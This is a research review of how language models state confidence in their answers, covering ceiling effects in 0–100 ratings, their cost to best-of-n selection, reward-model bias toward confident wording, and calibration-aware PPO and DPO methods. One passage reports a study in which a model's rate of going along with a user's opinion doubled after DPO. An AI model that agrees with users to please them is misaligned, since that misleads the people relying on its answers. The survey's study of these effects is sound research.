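On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher. The share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the seven models and was above 87% for six of them. AUROC ranged from 0.527 for the smaller Qwen model to 0.683 for Llama 3.1, so the ratings still contained some information about correctness. Cacioli attributes this information to the few ratings below the ceiling and argues that a deployed system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs.

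All seven models also failed a validity screen that Cacioli adapted from clinical personality tests. The screen splits ratings at 50 and fails a model if more than 95% fall on one side. This is too crude for judging selection, because the inflated coat scores from earlier (99, 98, 98, 97 and 96) would fail even though they put the right answer first. Two models gave no rating below 50 in more than 500 answers. Cacioli describes this as a constant output, but a mixture of 60s, 80s and 100s would give the same result. The ceiling rate has a milder form of this problem because it groups all ratings from 95 to 100. The study doesn't report how often two ratings were exactly equal.

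Cacioli also tried replacing the number with ten verbal classes like those Kumaran and colleagues used. Five models that had answered most questions correctly under the numeric prompt then got only 0.2% to 4.2% right. Llama 3.1 was still 65.2% accurate, but only on the 30.7% of its outputs that the program could parse. The DeepSeek model was 25.4% accurate on an even smaller share.

The prompt's wording probably caused much of the accuracy collapse. The model had to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, without reasoning or explanation, before it had given an answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked for confidence only after the model had answered. Cacioli cautions that simpler categories might work, and the collapse is poor evidence about compression either way.

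### What a ceiling does to best-of-n

The damage from a ceiling is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct for some question. A correct candidate reaches the top score with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, so the share of all candidates at the top is

$$h = pa + (1-p)b$$

Best-of-n returns one of the candidates at the top whenever there is one. If the program breaks ties at random and the candidates are independent, the accuracy with $n$ candidates is

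$$A_n = \bigl(1-(1-h)^n\bigr)\frac{pa}{h} + (1-h)^n\,\frac{p(1-a)}{1-h}$$

The second term covers the case in which no candidate reaches the top and the program picks at random from what is left. It shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, and accuracy tends to

$$A_\infty = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

For example, if $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.87$, then 91% of candidates are at the ceiling, close to the average in Cacioli's study.

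| Candidates | Accuracy of best-of-n | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 42.6% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 99.4% |

Nearly all the benefit of sampling more candidates comes from the second one. With ten candidates, at least one is almost always correct, but the program still returns a wrong answer more than half the time.

Rewriting the limit as odds shows why it is so low:

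$$\frac{A_\infty}{1-A_\infty} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

Selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$, which is only 1.11 here. Doubling the odds would take a ratio of 2, which would require at least half of the wrong answers to score below the ceiling, since $a$ can't exceed 1. The limiting accuracy is also at most $p/h$, a bound that doesn't require knowing $a$ and $b$ separately. If 91.7% of a question's candidates share the top score, even an unlimited number of samples can't raise accuracy by more than about 9% in relative terms.

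A ceiling makes selection harmful only if wrong answers reach the top score more often than correct ones, because the limit falls below $p$ only if $a < pa + (1-p)b$, which simplifies to $b > a$. Swapping the two values in the example, to $a = 0.87$ and $b = 0.97$, lowers accuracy from 40% to 37.4%. This can happen, since some models in the work of Phalod and of Iwase and colleagues ranked their answers slightly or clearly worse than chance. Usually, though, a ceiling means that choosing among ten answers gives about the same quality as generating one.

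The illustrative values are plausible. For a score with only two levels, AUROC with half credit for ties is $(1 + a - b)/2$, which gives 0.55 here. This is between the within-question averages for written 0–100 scores reported by Iwase and colleagues (0.53) and Taubenfeld and colleagues (56.1%). But the formula assumes a single ceiling value. If a model writes both 95 and 100, and the 100s are right more often, selection will do better than the formula predicts.

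Tied scores do less harm to a weighted vote than to best-of-n. When nearly all the scores tie, the weighted vote is effectively a plain majority vote, which may be quite good, while best-of-n does about as well as sampling a single answer.

### Missing numbers and repeated mistakes

A score can also be missing. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for ten confidence ratings on each of 50 problems from the AIME math competition. The study's program could extract a confidence on only 3 of the 50 problems. The stated confidence was nearly constant, with a mean of 0.92, on problems where the model's majority answer was usually wrong. Three problems are far too few to establish how the model rates its answers, even though the result looks like a ceiling. The extraction failure on the other 47 is better supported, and it is a practical problem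 for anyone who wants to rank answers by stated confidence.

Ding got readable confidence ratings on 39 of 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the correctness of the majority answer was 0.21. For P(True), on all 50 questions, it was 0.19. Both intervals included zero, so the results are consistent with no signal from either score. The test also compares scores across questions rather than among candidate answers to the same question.

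Ding's audit mostly concerns agreement among a model's own samples, and it suggests a second way to have too little to rank, which is that the samples may contain few different answers. In the main data, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in all. On the same GPQA questions, an average of 89% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on the majority answer, compared with 82% for the mini version, although gpt-4.1's majority answers were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). In 77% of gpt-4.1's results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results.

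If a model gives the same wrong answer 49 times out of 50, five samples will contain an alternative only about 10% of the time, so even a perfect self-score would rarely help. Ding notes that the pattern is consistent with post-training concentrating a model's probability on one answer, but doesn't identify the cause.

### Do larger models escape the ceiling?

Seven models of at most 9 billion parameters are a narrow base for a claim about chat models in general. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested 33 models available in March and April 2026. Each model gave one answer, with a confidence from 0 to 100, to each of up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

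Cacioli applied the validity screen again, this time with the dividing line at 90. Only the four Gemma 3 models failed, while 28 models passed and one was indeterminate. So the extreme crowding in the seven small models is not a general property of tuned models. The atlas also corrects a scoring error in the papers that introduced the screen, but the error doesn't affect the smaller study's ceiling rates.

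Size isn't the whole explanation, though. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.565, and GPT-5.4, a commercial flagship, had 0.649, both well below the 0.793 of the open GPT-oss-20B. The screen is also easy to pass. A model can pass while giving a confidence of 90 or more to 94% of its wrong answers, and if 90 were its top score, best-of-n could raise its accuracy from 40% to at most 41.5%.

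A model's AUROC can improve without the model becoming less confident in its mistakes. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but Cacioli traced most of the gain to the newer model correctly answering questions that the older one had got confidently wrong. On 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 90.8. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.5 on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 had got right, so its mistakes look much easier to separate from its correct answers than Gemma 4's do.

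ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a similar contrast among 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of the scale, and its answers were right more often as its confidence rose. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ratings were either close to 25, the level of a random guess, or between 80 and 100. But a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can spread its scores widely on such a test just by noticing which questions are hopeless.

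Data on repeated ratings are scarcer. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, a 2026 paper, Claude's repeated ratings on the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro and 0.127 on the harder GPQA. A spread of about 2 points out of 100 leaves little room for ranking. A spread of about 13 points would leave plenty if correct answers tended to get the higher ratings, but these figures don't show whether they did.

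Small reasoning models released more recently still report mostly high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of math problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong responses clustered at the same few high values as correct ones. Even so, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence still somewhat separated correct responses from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.72 on eight math benchmarks.

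The crowding also persisted when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve, and the model still used few distinct values per question. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model writes. The strength of the update to a value $i$ is proportional to $\pi_i$, the probability that the model writes it, so training hardly changes the probability of a rating the model almost never gives, however useful that rating would be.

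### Other prompts and other answers to the same question

Both of Cacioli's studies used short prompts, and a longer exchange might bring out more varied ratings. Rewording alone seems to do little. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. When a differently worded question asked for a percentage, all five models remained overconfident, and the gap changed by less than 10 points in four of them. But these results concern the level of confidence, and a model could be equally overconfident under two prompts while ranking its answers better under one. Tian and colleagues got much better calibration from a bigger change to the prompt, which was to ask for several guesses together.

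A more important limitation is that the ceiling studies took one answer per question, so their AUROCs could overstate how useful confidence is for selection. In the seven-model study, average confidence varied with question difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.50), which raises a pooled AUROC but doesn't help choose among answers to the same question.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) come closer to the right comparison because they had models rate all four options of each MMLU question separately. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that wrote 100% for every option would have a calibration error of 0.75. The tuned Gemma 3 27B had a calibration error of 0.68. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), was 0.65. A model that wrote 93%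 for every option would get almost exactly the same two scores.

For this model, then, the written percentages probably carry almost no information about which option is right. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, was overconfident but could still tell many of the options apart. A constant confidence of 66% would match its calibration error of 0.41 but would give a Brier score of 0.36, and the model's was 0.25. Some test options are easy to dismiss, though, and a model's own wrong answers are likely to be harder to spot because they were plausible enough for the model to generate.

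### A finer score behind the written number

Cacioli writes of saturated ratings that "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted." That is true of the written ratings, but there may still be a finer score inside the model, and the results of Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that P(True) gives partial access to one. The argument that saturation leaves too little to rank is therefore weaker against P(True) than against written scores.

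*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the difference. It traces inflated written confidence to a small set of model components that don't respond to whether an answer is correct and are poorly aligned with the computation that tracks facts. If so, a separate tendency to write high numbers has partly replaced a good internal score, and the written number is not just that score rounded.

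P(True) scores can also crowd together. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the tuned Gemma 3 4B had a P(True) calibration error of 0.65, so it must have put a high probability on "true" for most of the wrong options. Its scores may differ in the third decimal place, but those differences help rank answers only if they are larger than the noise.

### Is preference tuning the cause?

The ceiling studies alone can't show whether preference tuning is responsible, because they measure models only after all their training, with no earlier version to compare. Cacioli planned to test stated confidence in an untuned Llama model but dropped the test before registration because the model didn't state any. One of the seven saturated models also fits the theory less well. DeepSeek fine-tuned its Llama model on R1's example responses without a separate preference stage, although the model could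 have picked up habits that R1 had learned from preference training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compare six base models with their tuned versions. On average, the calibration error of P(True) rose from 0.10 to 0.29 with tuning and the usual chat format, and that of written percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. One proposed cause is that reward models give higher scores to confident-sounding responses. But the comparison covers everything between the base model and the finished one, including supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that preference tuning caused the increase.

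The same results also show that a model may not have ranked answers well even before tuning. The base Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated on P(True), with an error of 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.1875 it would have scored by giving every option a 25% chance. P(True) therefore hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones even before tuning ruined the model's calibration.

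*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) isolates the preference step, using published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.82 in the SFT model to 2.15 after DPO, then to 1.94 after further training on automatically checked answers. Preference tuning made this model's token probabilities more concentrated, but the entropy of an answer token doesn't show whether the model's ratings of its own answers moved closer together or changed order.

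## Does preference tuning change the order of answers or only the level of confidence?

To find out how preference tuning affects the ranking, a researcher needs an SFT model and the preference-tuned model made from it. Both models would score the same candidates, and the researcher would compare their within-question discrimination.

Both models need to score the same candidates because tuning changes a model's answers as well as its scores. Suppose the SFT model ranks the correct candidate higher in 65% of pairs drawn from its own answers, and the tuned model does so in 58% of pairs drawn from its own. The tuned model may have become a worse judge, or its remaining mistakes may have become harder to spot. Having each model score both sets of answers can distinguish these explanations. If both models get 65% on the SFT model's answers and 58% on the tuned model's, tuning hasn't made the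 model a worse judge, but best-of-n selection would still be weaker with the tuned model.

The rank correlation between the two models' scores for the same candidates is a more direct test of whether the order changed than a comparison of their discrimination. Discrimination can stay equal when the order changes, because two wrong answers can swap places without affecting it, and losses on some questions can cancel gains on others. Written ratings also vary from run to run, so a correlation of 0.8 between the models is hard to interpret without the correlation between two runs of the SFT model on the same candidates.

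Several of the studies below run parts of this test, but none runs all of it. They provide much more evidence about the level of confidence than about the order of answers.

### What reward models favor

An early clue comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. A chat model trained to maximize those scores would gain almost six points on average by replacing a hedged opening with a plain one, whether or not the answer that follows is right.

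The human preference data behind this reward model leaned slightly the same way. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also a little more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked certainty. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. These results concern phrases in ordinary answers, and a model that stops hedging might still give informative confidence scores when prompted for them.

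*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the stated confidence of published SFT models with that of their preference-tuned versions. It paired an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with its PPO version, and Tülu 2 7B with its DPO version. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The tuned models gave mostly the highest ratings, while the SFT models used more of the scale. The same pattern appeared on five other datasets.

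Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They attached a made-up confidence to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high and from 0 to 3 for low, and checked which response the reward model scored higher.

| Condition | What the reward model compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | Better response and worse response | Mostly prefers the better one |
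| Reversed | Better response with low confidence and worse response with high confidence | Prefers the worse one much more often than before |
| Better response only | The same text with high and with low confidence | Prefers high confidence |
| Worse response only | The same text with high and with low confidence | Prefers high confidence |

These results come from ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO training, and the Tülu 2 DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because DPO builds an implicit reward into the model's probabilities. Other reward models had the same bias to varying degrees. Removing the instructions that explained the confidence scale weakened the bias but didn't eliminate it.

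The strongest evidence against the reward models is that they give worse responses higher scores for expressing high confidence, when a model that tracked quality would score a bad response higher for expressing low confidence. But if a reward model pushes up the confidence of good and bad responses alike, it would seem to change only the level of confidence, not the order of the answers.

### How an even push can cost discrimination

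DPO treats the reward of a response as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. Here $\pi$ is the tuned model's probability of the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model's, and $\beta$ controls how far tuning may move the model. PPO with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model aims at the same solution. Now suppose the reward for answer $y$ with stated confidence $s$ is $q(y) + bs$, so that each extra point of confidence earns the same bonus $b$ for every answer. Once the answer to question $x$ is fixed, the probability that the tuned model writes $s$ is

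$$\pi(s \mid x, y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x, y)\; e^{bs/\beta}$$

The quality term $q(y)$ has dropped out, so the push really is the same for right and wrong answers.

Before tuning, a hypothetical model that writes only 8 or 10 gives a 10 to 50% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. If the bonus multiplies the odds of writing 10 by nine, those shares rise to 90% and 79%. Discrimination, with half credit for ties, then falls from 60% to 55%. Under the ceiling formula given earlier, the maximum factor by which best-of-n can multiply the odds of a correct answer falls from 1.67 to 1.13.

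Correct candidates are still more likely than incorrect ones to get a 10, and the ratio between the two groups' odds is exactly what it was before tuning. The model's judgment has survived, but the written number reflects it much less well because both groups now get the same value most of the time. Level and order are therefore partly linked for verbalized confidence. On a scale with a maximum and few steps, a change in level can create ties that make it harder to distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones.

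The calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum, that the bonus is the same everywhere, and that the reward model scores responses containing confidence numbers during training. The last assumption fails if no training prompt includes a request for those numbers. Leng and colleagues trained models both with and without such requests, so their results can be used to test the idea.

### Before and after PPO

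They started from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained each with PPO on 20,480 prompts. The prompts in the ordinary PPO run included no requests for confidence. A second run used the same reward model but added a confidence request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the biased reward model could score the stated numbers directly. Each model then answered questions from six datasets, sometimes directly and sometimes after step-by-step reasoning, and rated its confidence.

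For Llama with step-by-step reasoning, three of the datasets look like this:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average rating | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SFT | 54.8% | 0.437 | 9.85 | 0.514 |
| | PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 9.96 | 0.523 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 74.3% | 0.255 | 9.98 | 0.504 |
| SciQ | SFT | 85.6% | 0.094 | 9.50 | 0.650 |
| | PPO | 87.9% | 0.086 | 9.65 | 0.676 |
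| | PPO with confidence requests | 86.8% | 0.127 | 9.95 | 0.545 |
| CommonsenseQA | SFT | 71.0% | 0.193 | 9.03 | 0.616 |
| | PPO | 73.6% | 0.177 | 9.13 | 0.629 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 71.9% | 0.265 | 9.85 | 0.562 |

The implied average rating in the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE, and does not appear in the paper. This sum equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every rating it uses, because ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy. If the model is underconfident at some ratings, its true average is lower than the one in the table.

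ECE is misleading here because it can fall when accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence ratings don't change. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 after PPO only because the model got more questions right. Its confidence rose slightly, and if its average rating had instead stayed at 9.85 while accuracy rose to 73.9%, ECE would have fallen further, to 0.246.

Leng and colleagues write in their summary that ordinary PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC, but their table shows less harm for Llama. Over the six datasets and two prompt styles, its ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, and its AUROC rose in six and fell in six. Mistral's results were also mixed. With step-by-step reasoning, its AUROC barely changed on GSM8K (0.528 to 0.523) and CommonsenseQA (0.621 to 0.624) but fell on SciQ (0.624 to 0.579).

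In the run with confidence requests, Llama's average rating rose close to the maximum, and its AUROC fell below the SFT model's on all three datasets in the table. If the implied average is right, the model rated fewer than 2% of its GSM8K answers below 10. This matches the prediction from the calculation above for a reward model that receives the ratings as input and gives higher scores to responses with high ratings.

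Leng and colleagues also blame the uncorrected reward model for this run's poorer calibration. They suspect that repeating the same confidence instructions in the training prompts separately harmed the model's conversation skills, and conversation scores did drop as the share of such prompts increased. The model's ranking held up much better when they trained it on the same prompts with a corrected reward model. For Llama answering directly, the average AUROC over the six datasets was 0.551 for the SFT model, 0.506 after training with the biased reward model, and 0.556 with the corrected one. Repetitive prompts can't explain the difference between the two training runs, since both used them.

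Mistral lost less in the run with confidence requests, where its average AUROC when answering directly fell from 0.550 to 0.536. The training settings may be the reason, because Mistral's penalty for drifting from the SFT model was five times as large as Llama's and its learning rate was one fifth as large. A larger penalty means a larger $\beta$ in the formula above, and therefore a weaker push.

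### Small changes from a low starting point

Published DPO models look much like the ordinary PPO models. These are average AUROCs over all six datasets:

| Model and method | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | Direct answer | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.570 | 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | Direct answer | 0.550 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | Direct answer | 0.523 | 0.532 |
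| Llama 3 8B, DPO | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.558 | 0.577 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Direct answer | 0.550 | 0.553 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.570 | 0.564 |

The PPO and DPO rows for Llama start from different SFT models. No average moved by more than 0.02, and the increases and decreases roughly cancel. Individual datasets moved more, but the samples are small. On SciQ, Llama's SFT model gave only 144 wrong answers with step-by-step reasoning, so chance alone could shift its AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03.

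The SFT models' AUROC of 0.55 was already close to chance, so they had very little ability to rank answers that tuning could have reduced. The results are therefore weak evidence that tuning changed the level of confidence but not the order of answers. The implied ratings on GSM8K suggest that Llama's confidence was clustered near the top of the scale even before PPO.

These AUROCs are also pooled over single answers to different questions, so they could stay the same even if a model got worse at ranking its own answers to the same question. The results are decent evidence that small models' stated confidence still helps predict which questions they can answer after ordinary preference tuning, but only weak evidence that it still helps with best-of-n selection.

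### Rewarding the right confidence

The corrected reward model comes from a method called PPO-M. Leng and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs, with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and made two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence ($h$) and one with a random low confidence ($l$). They then trained the existing reward model $R$ further by minimizing

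$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,&\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)\\
&+\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x$ is the prompt with a request for confidence. The loss falls when the reward model prefers high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Nobody has to know whether either response is factually correct.

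Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is. The program removes the stated confidence from the response, gets a reward $\hat r$ for the bare text, and compares it with a running average $\Delta r$ of past rewards. With the confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

The group set $w$ to 2. After each batch, the running average moves a tenth of the way towards that batch's mean reward. If the average is 0.5 and a response earns 1.5, a confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.3 and a confidence of 0.2 lowers it to 0.9. If the response instead earns −0.5, a confidence of 0.9 lowers its reward to −1.3 and a confidence of 0.2 raises it to 0.1.

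PPO-M seems better suited to selection because it contrasts a better and a worse response to the same prompt. PPO-C compares each response with an average over all prompts. A response can beat that average merely because its prompt tends to get high rewards, so a model could get much of the bonus by learning which prompts are easy. The PPO-C bonus is also linear in $s$, so it is always largest at a confidence of 0 or 1, which encourages extreme ratings and therefore ties.

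Both methods were much better at lowering ECE than at improving the ranking. Leng and colleagues describe the methods' AUROCs as consistently higher, but for Llama with step-by-step reasoning, ordinary PPO had the best AUROC on both SciQ and CommonsenseQA. The contrast is sharpest for Mistral answering SciQ questions directly, where PPO-M cut ECE from 0.097 to 0.011 but AUROC fell from 0.550 to 0.509.

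A shift in which rating a model favors could produce that combination. The group examined token probabilities on TruthfulQA and found that the PPO model favored a rating of 10 and the PPO-M model favored 9. Mistral answered 88.8% of the SciQ questions correctly, so if it had rated every answer 9, its ratings would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking the answers. Strengthening PPO-C by raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 had a similar effect on Llama. ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.443 to 0.349, and AUROC fell from 0.555 to 0.486.

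Adding the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and training existing DPO models a little further gave the most encouraging result. With step-by-step reasoning, average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.657 for Mistral and from 0.577 to 0.628 for Llama. More training on the same preference pairs without the confidence terms raised Mistral to 0.609 and Llama to 0.580, so about half of Mistral's gain, but almost none of Llama's, came from the extra training.

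The effect of preference tuning on the order of answers therefore depends on the reward. A reward that favors high stated confidence on every answer removes differences in confidence between answers, but tuning can create such differences if the reward favors high confidence only on better answers. Ordinary preference data contains few stated confidences, which may be why ordinary tuning left the pooled AUROC roughly unchanged.

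### Many answers to the same question

Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested the ranking of answers within each question. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the 500 math problems in MATH500. Each version wrote 100 candidate answers per problem and judged its own. To score an answer, they used a version of P(True). They ended the judging prompt just before the verdict and divided the model's probability of a check mark by its combined probability of a check mark and a cross.

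Both before and after post-training, this self-score gave a usable order, ranking candidates better by per-question AUROC than three scores based on the likelihood of the text. The paper plots the AUROCs as curves without giving averages, but it reports that the average rank correlation between score and correctness within a question fell from 0.355 in the base model to about 0.21 in the tuned one.

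This looks like a heavy loss, but the rank correlation depends on how many of the candidates are correct. With many candidates and no ties, a question with a share $p$ of correct candidates and an AUROC of $A$ has a rank correlation of

$$\rho = (2A - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

If $A$ is 0.70, $\rho$ is 0.35 when half the candidates are correct and 0.21 when 90% are correct. These are almost exactly the two reported values. Single-attempt accuracy averaged 48.8% for the base model and 80.1% for the tuned one, so fewer wrong answers could account for much of the drop in $\rho$, perhaps all of it.

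Cheng and colleagues also computed the self-score's correlation over all candidates for all problems together, and the result supports the same conclusion. The correlation was 0.483 in the base model and 0.474 in the tuned model. When they kept only problems that the model got right less than half the time, it was 0.267 and 0.219. The tuned model does slightly worse on these hard problems, but the gap is much smaller than the fall from 0.355 to 0.21. However, the two hard subsets contain different problems, and pooling again includes comparisons between answers to different questions, which selection doesn't need.

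A score based on the average token probability did much worse. Its correlation over all problems went from a weak but useful 0.252 in the base model to −0.148 in the tuned one. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to fluent, confident-sounding wrong answers. On a fixed set of answers, a strictly increasing change in a score can't reverse the sign of a rank correlation, so a reversal would mean the order had changed. Here the answers changed too, so the reversal doesn't prove that tuning reordered anything, but it does show that one score can stop working after tuning while another from the same model keeps working.

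The best-of-n selection results are harder to compare because the paper again relies on plots, but it does report the effect of one change to the judging prompt. Inserting a countdown such as "50, 49, 48" before the verdict, which gives the model more tokens to process without any written reasoning, raised the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate by about nine points in the base model and three in the tuned one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tuned model's answers were already concentrated on correct ones, leaving less room for selection to improve accuracy.

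Weighting a vote by the self-score gave about 75% accuracy for the base model and 87% for the tuned model. The paper lists 69.8% as the plain majority vote for both. That figure is plausible for the base model and would mean a gain of about five points. It can hardly be right for the tuned model's own answers, because a majority vote is very unlikely to do ten points worse than a single attempt. It is therefore unclear how much the weights helped the tuned model.

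Each version also judged only its own candidates, in a different prompt format, and only the tuned model reasoned before writing its solutions. The comparison also covers everything Qwen's developers did after pretraining. Even a clear loss of within-question discrimination therefore couldn't have been attributed to preference tuning.

### Training on checkable answers

Another possible cause of overconfidence is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer to a math or coding problem is right. Many developers now do this after preference tuning, and it can make a model overconfident even if no person or reward model rates confident prose higher.

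Suppose a model faces a group of similar questions on which option A is right 70% of the time, and nothing in the questions tells it which ones. If $p$ is the probability it gives to A, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels minimizes

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

and the best value is $p = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer maximizes

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

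and the best value is $p = 1$. For a second group on which A is right 90% of the time, supervised training leads to 0.9 and reinforcement learning again leads to 1. The model becomes overconfident on both groups, and it also loses the difference between them. In practice, training stops before it gets that far, and a penalty for drifting may hold it back, so the probabilities crowd together near the top before they actually tie.

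These are probabilities of answers, and a model's P(True) or written rating may not follow them. But a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will rarely sample another, so there could still be fewer different answers to choose from.

As this argument predicts, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B gives well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data make calibration worse. The DPO pairs were built from training labels rather than human preferences. The chosen response was the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for GSM8K and TriviaQA, an empty string. So DPO can damage calibration even when the data doesn't favor confident language. However, the starting model had already gone through post-training, and the finding concerns the level of confidence rather than the order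 of candidates.

Open training pipelines let researchers test a model after each stage and see which one caused a change. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through all three stages and measured how often it went along with a user's opinion. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. The Tülu 3 entropy figures in the previous section suggest that DPO and reinforcement learning both affect confidence, with entropy dropping more at DPO.

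OLMo 3 also shows that preference tuning has moved away from collecting human opinions. In 125,000 of its DPO pairs, the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. A GPT model judged the responses for another 125,000 pairs. A human annotator bias against hedging, like the one in the 2024 study, could enter these data only indirectly.

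Two other papers compare SFT and DPO checkpoints on related properties. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores how faithfully a model's wording reflects its uncertainty. With no added prompt, the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B both averaged 0.40 over ten datasets, although scores on individual datasets changed, including a fall from 0.45 to 0.28 on MMLU and a rise from 0.18 to 0.28 on SciQ. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares base, SFT and DPO checkpoints on error verifiability, or how easily someone can tell from a response whether it is right.

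Neither comparison settles whether DPO changes how a model ranks its own candidate answers. The Tülu 3 checkpoints would allow researchers to test this without new training. They could sample a few dozen answers per question from the SFT and DPO versions and have each version score both sets. They could then repeat this with the final model to see what reinforcement learning adds.

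## Can compressed scores be made to distinguish answers again?

When a model gives nearly every answer a confidence score of 95, a program can recover a ranking only if the model still contains some information about which answers are right. There is good evidence that it often does. It is much less clear whether that information can distinguish between answers to the same question, and the same uncertainty applies to most of the proposed remedies.

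### What the hidden states contain

As a model reads each token, its layers compute lists of numbers called hidden states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses these to study when a model forms the confidence it later writes down. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked for a confidence class, with no reasoning allowed. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might form an assessment while processing the answer and store it. The hidden state at the line break right after the answer can help distinguish these possibilities, because the model reads from left to right and that state can't depend on the later request.

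The group intervened on that state in four ways:

- **Steering.** They found the direction in which hidden states differ between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then pushed the state along it. This raised or lowered the written rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in later layers, 30 to 35.
- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, and confidence collapsed to the lowest class. Restoring only the original state at the line break brought part of it back.
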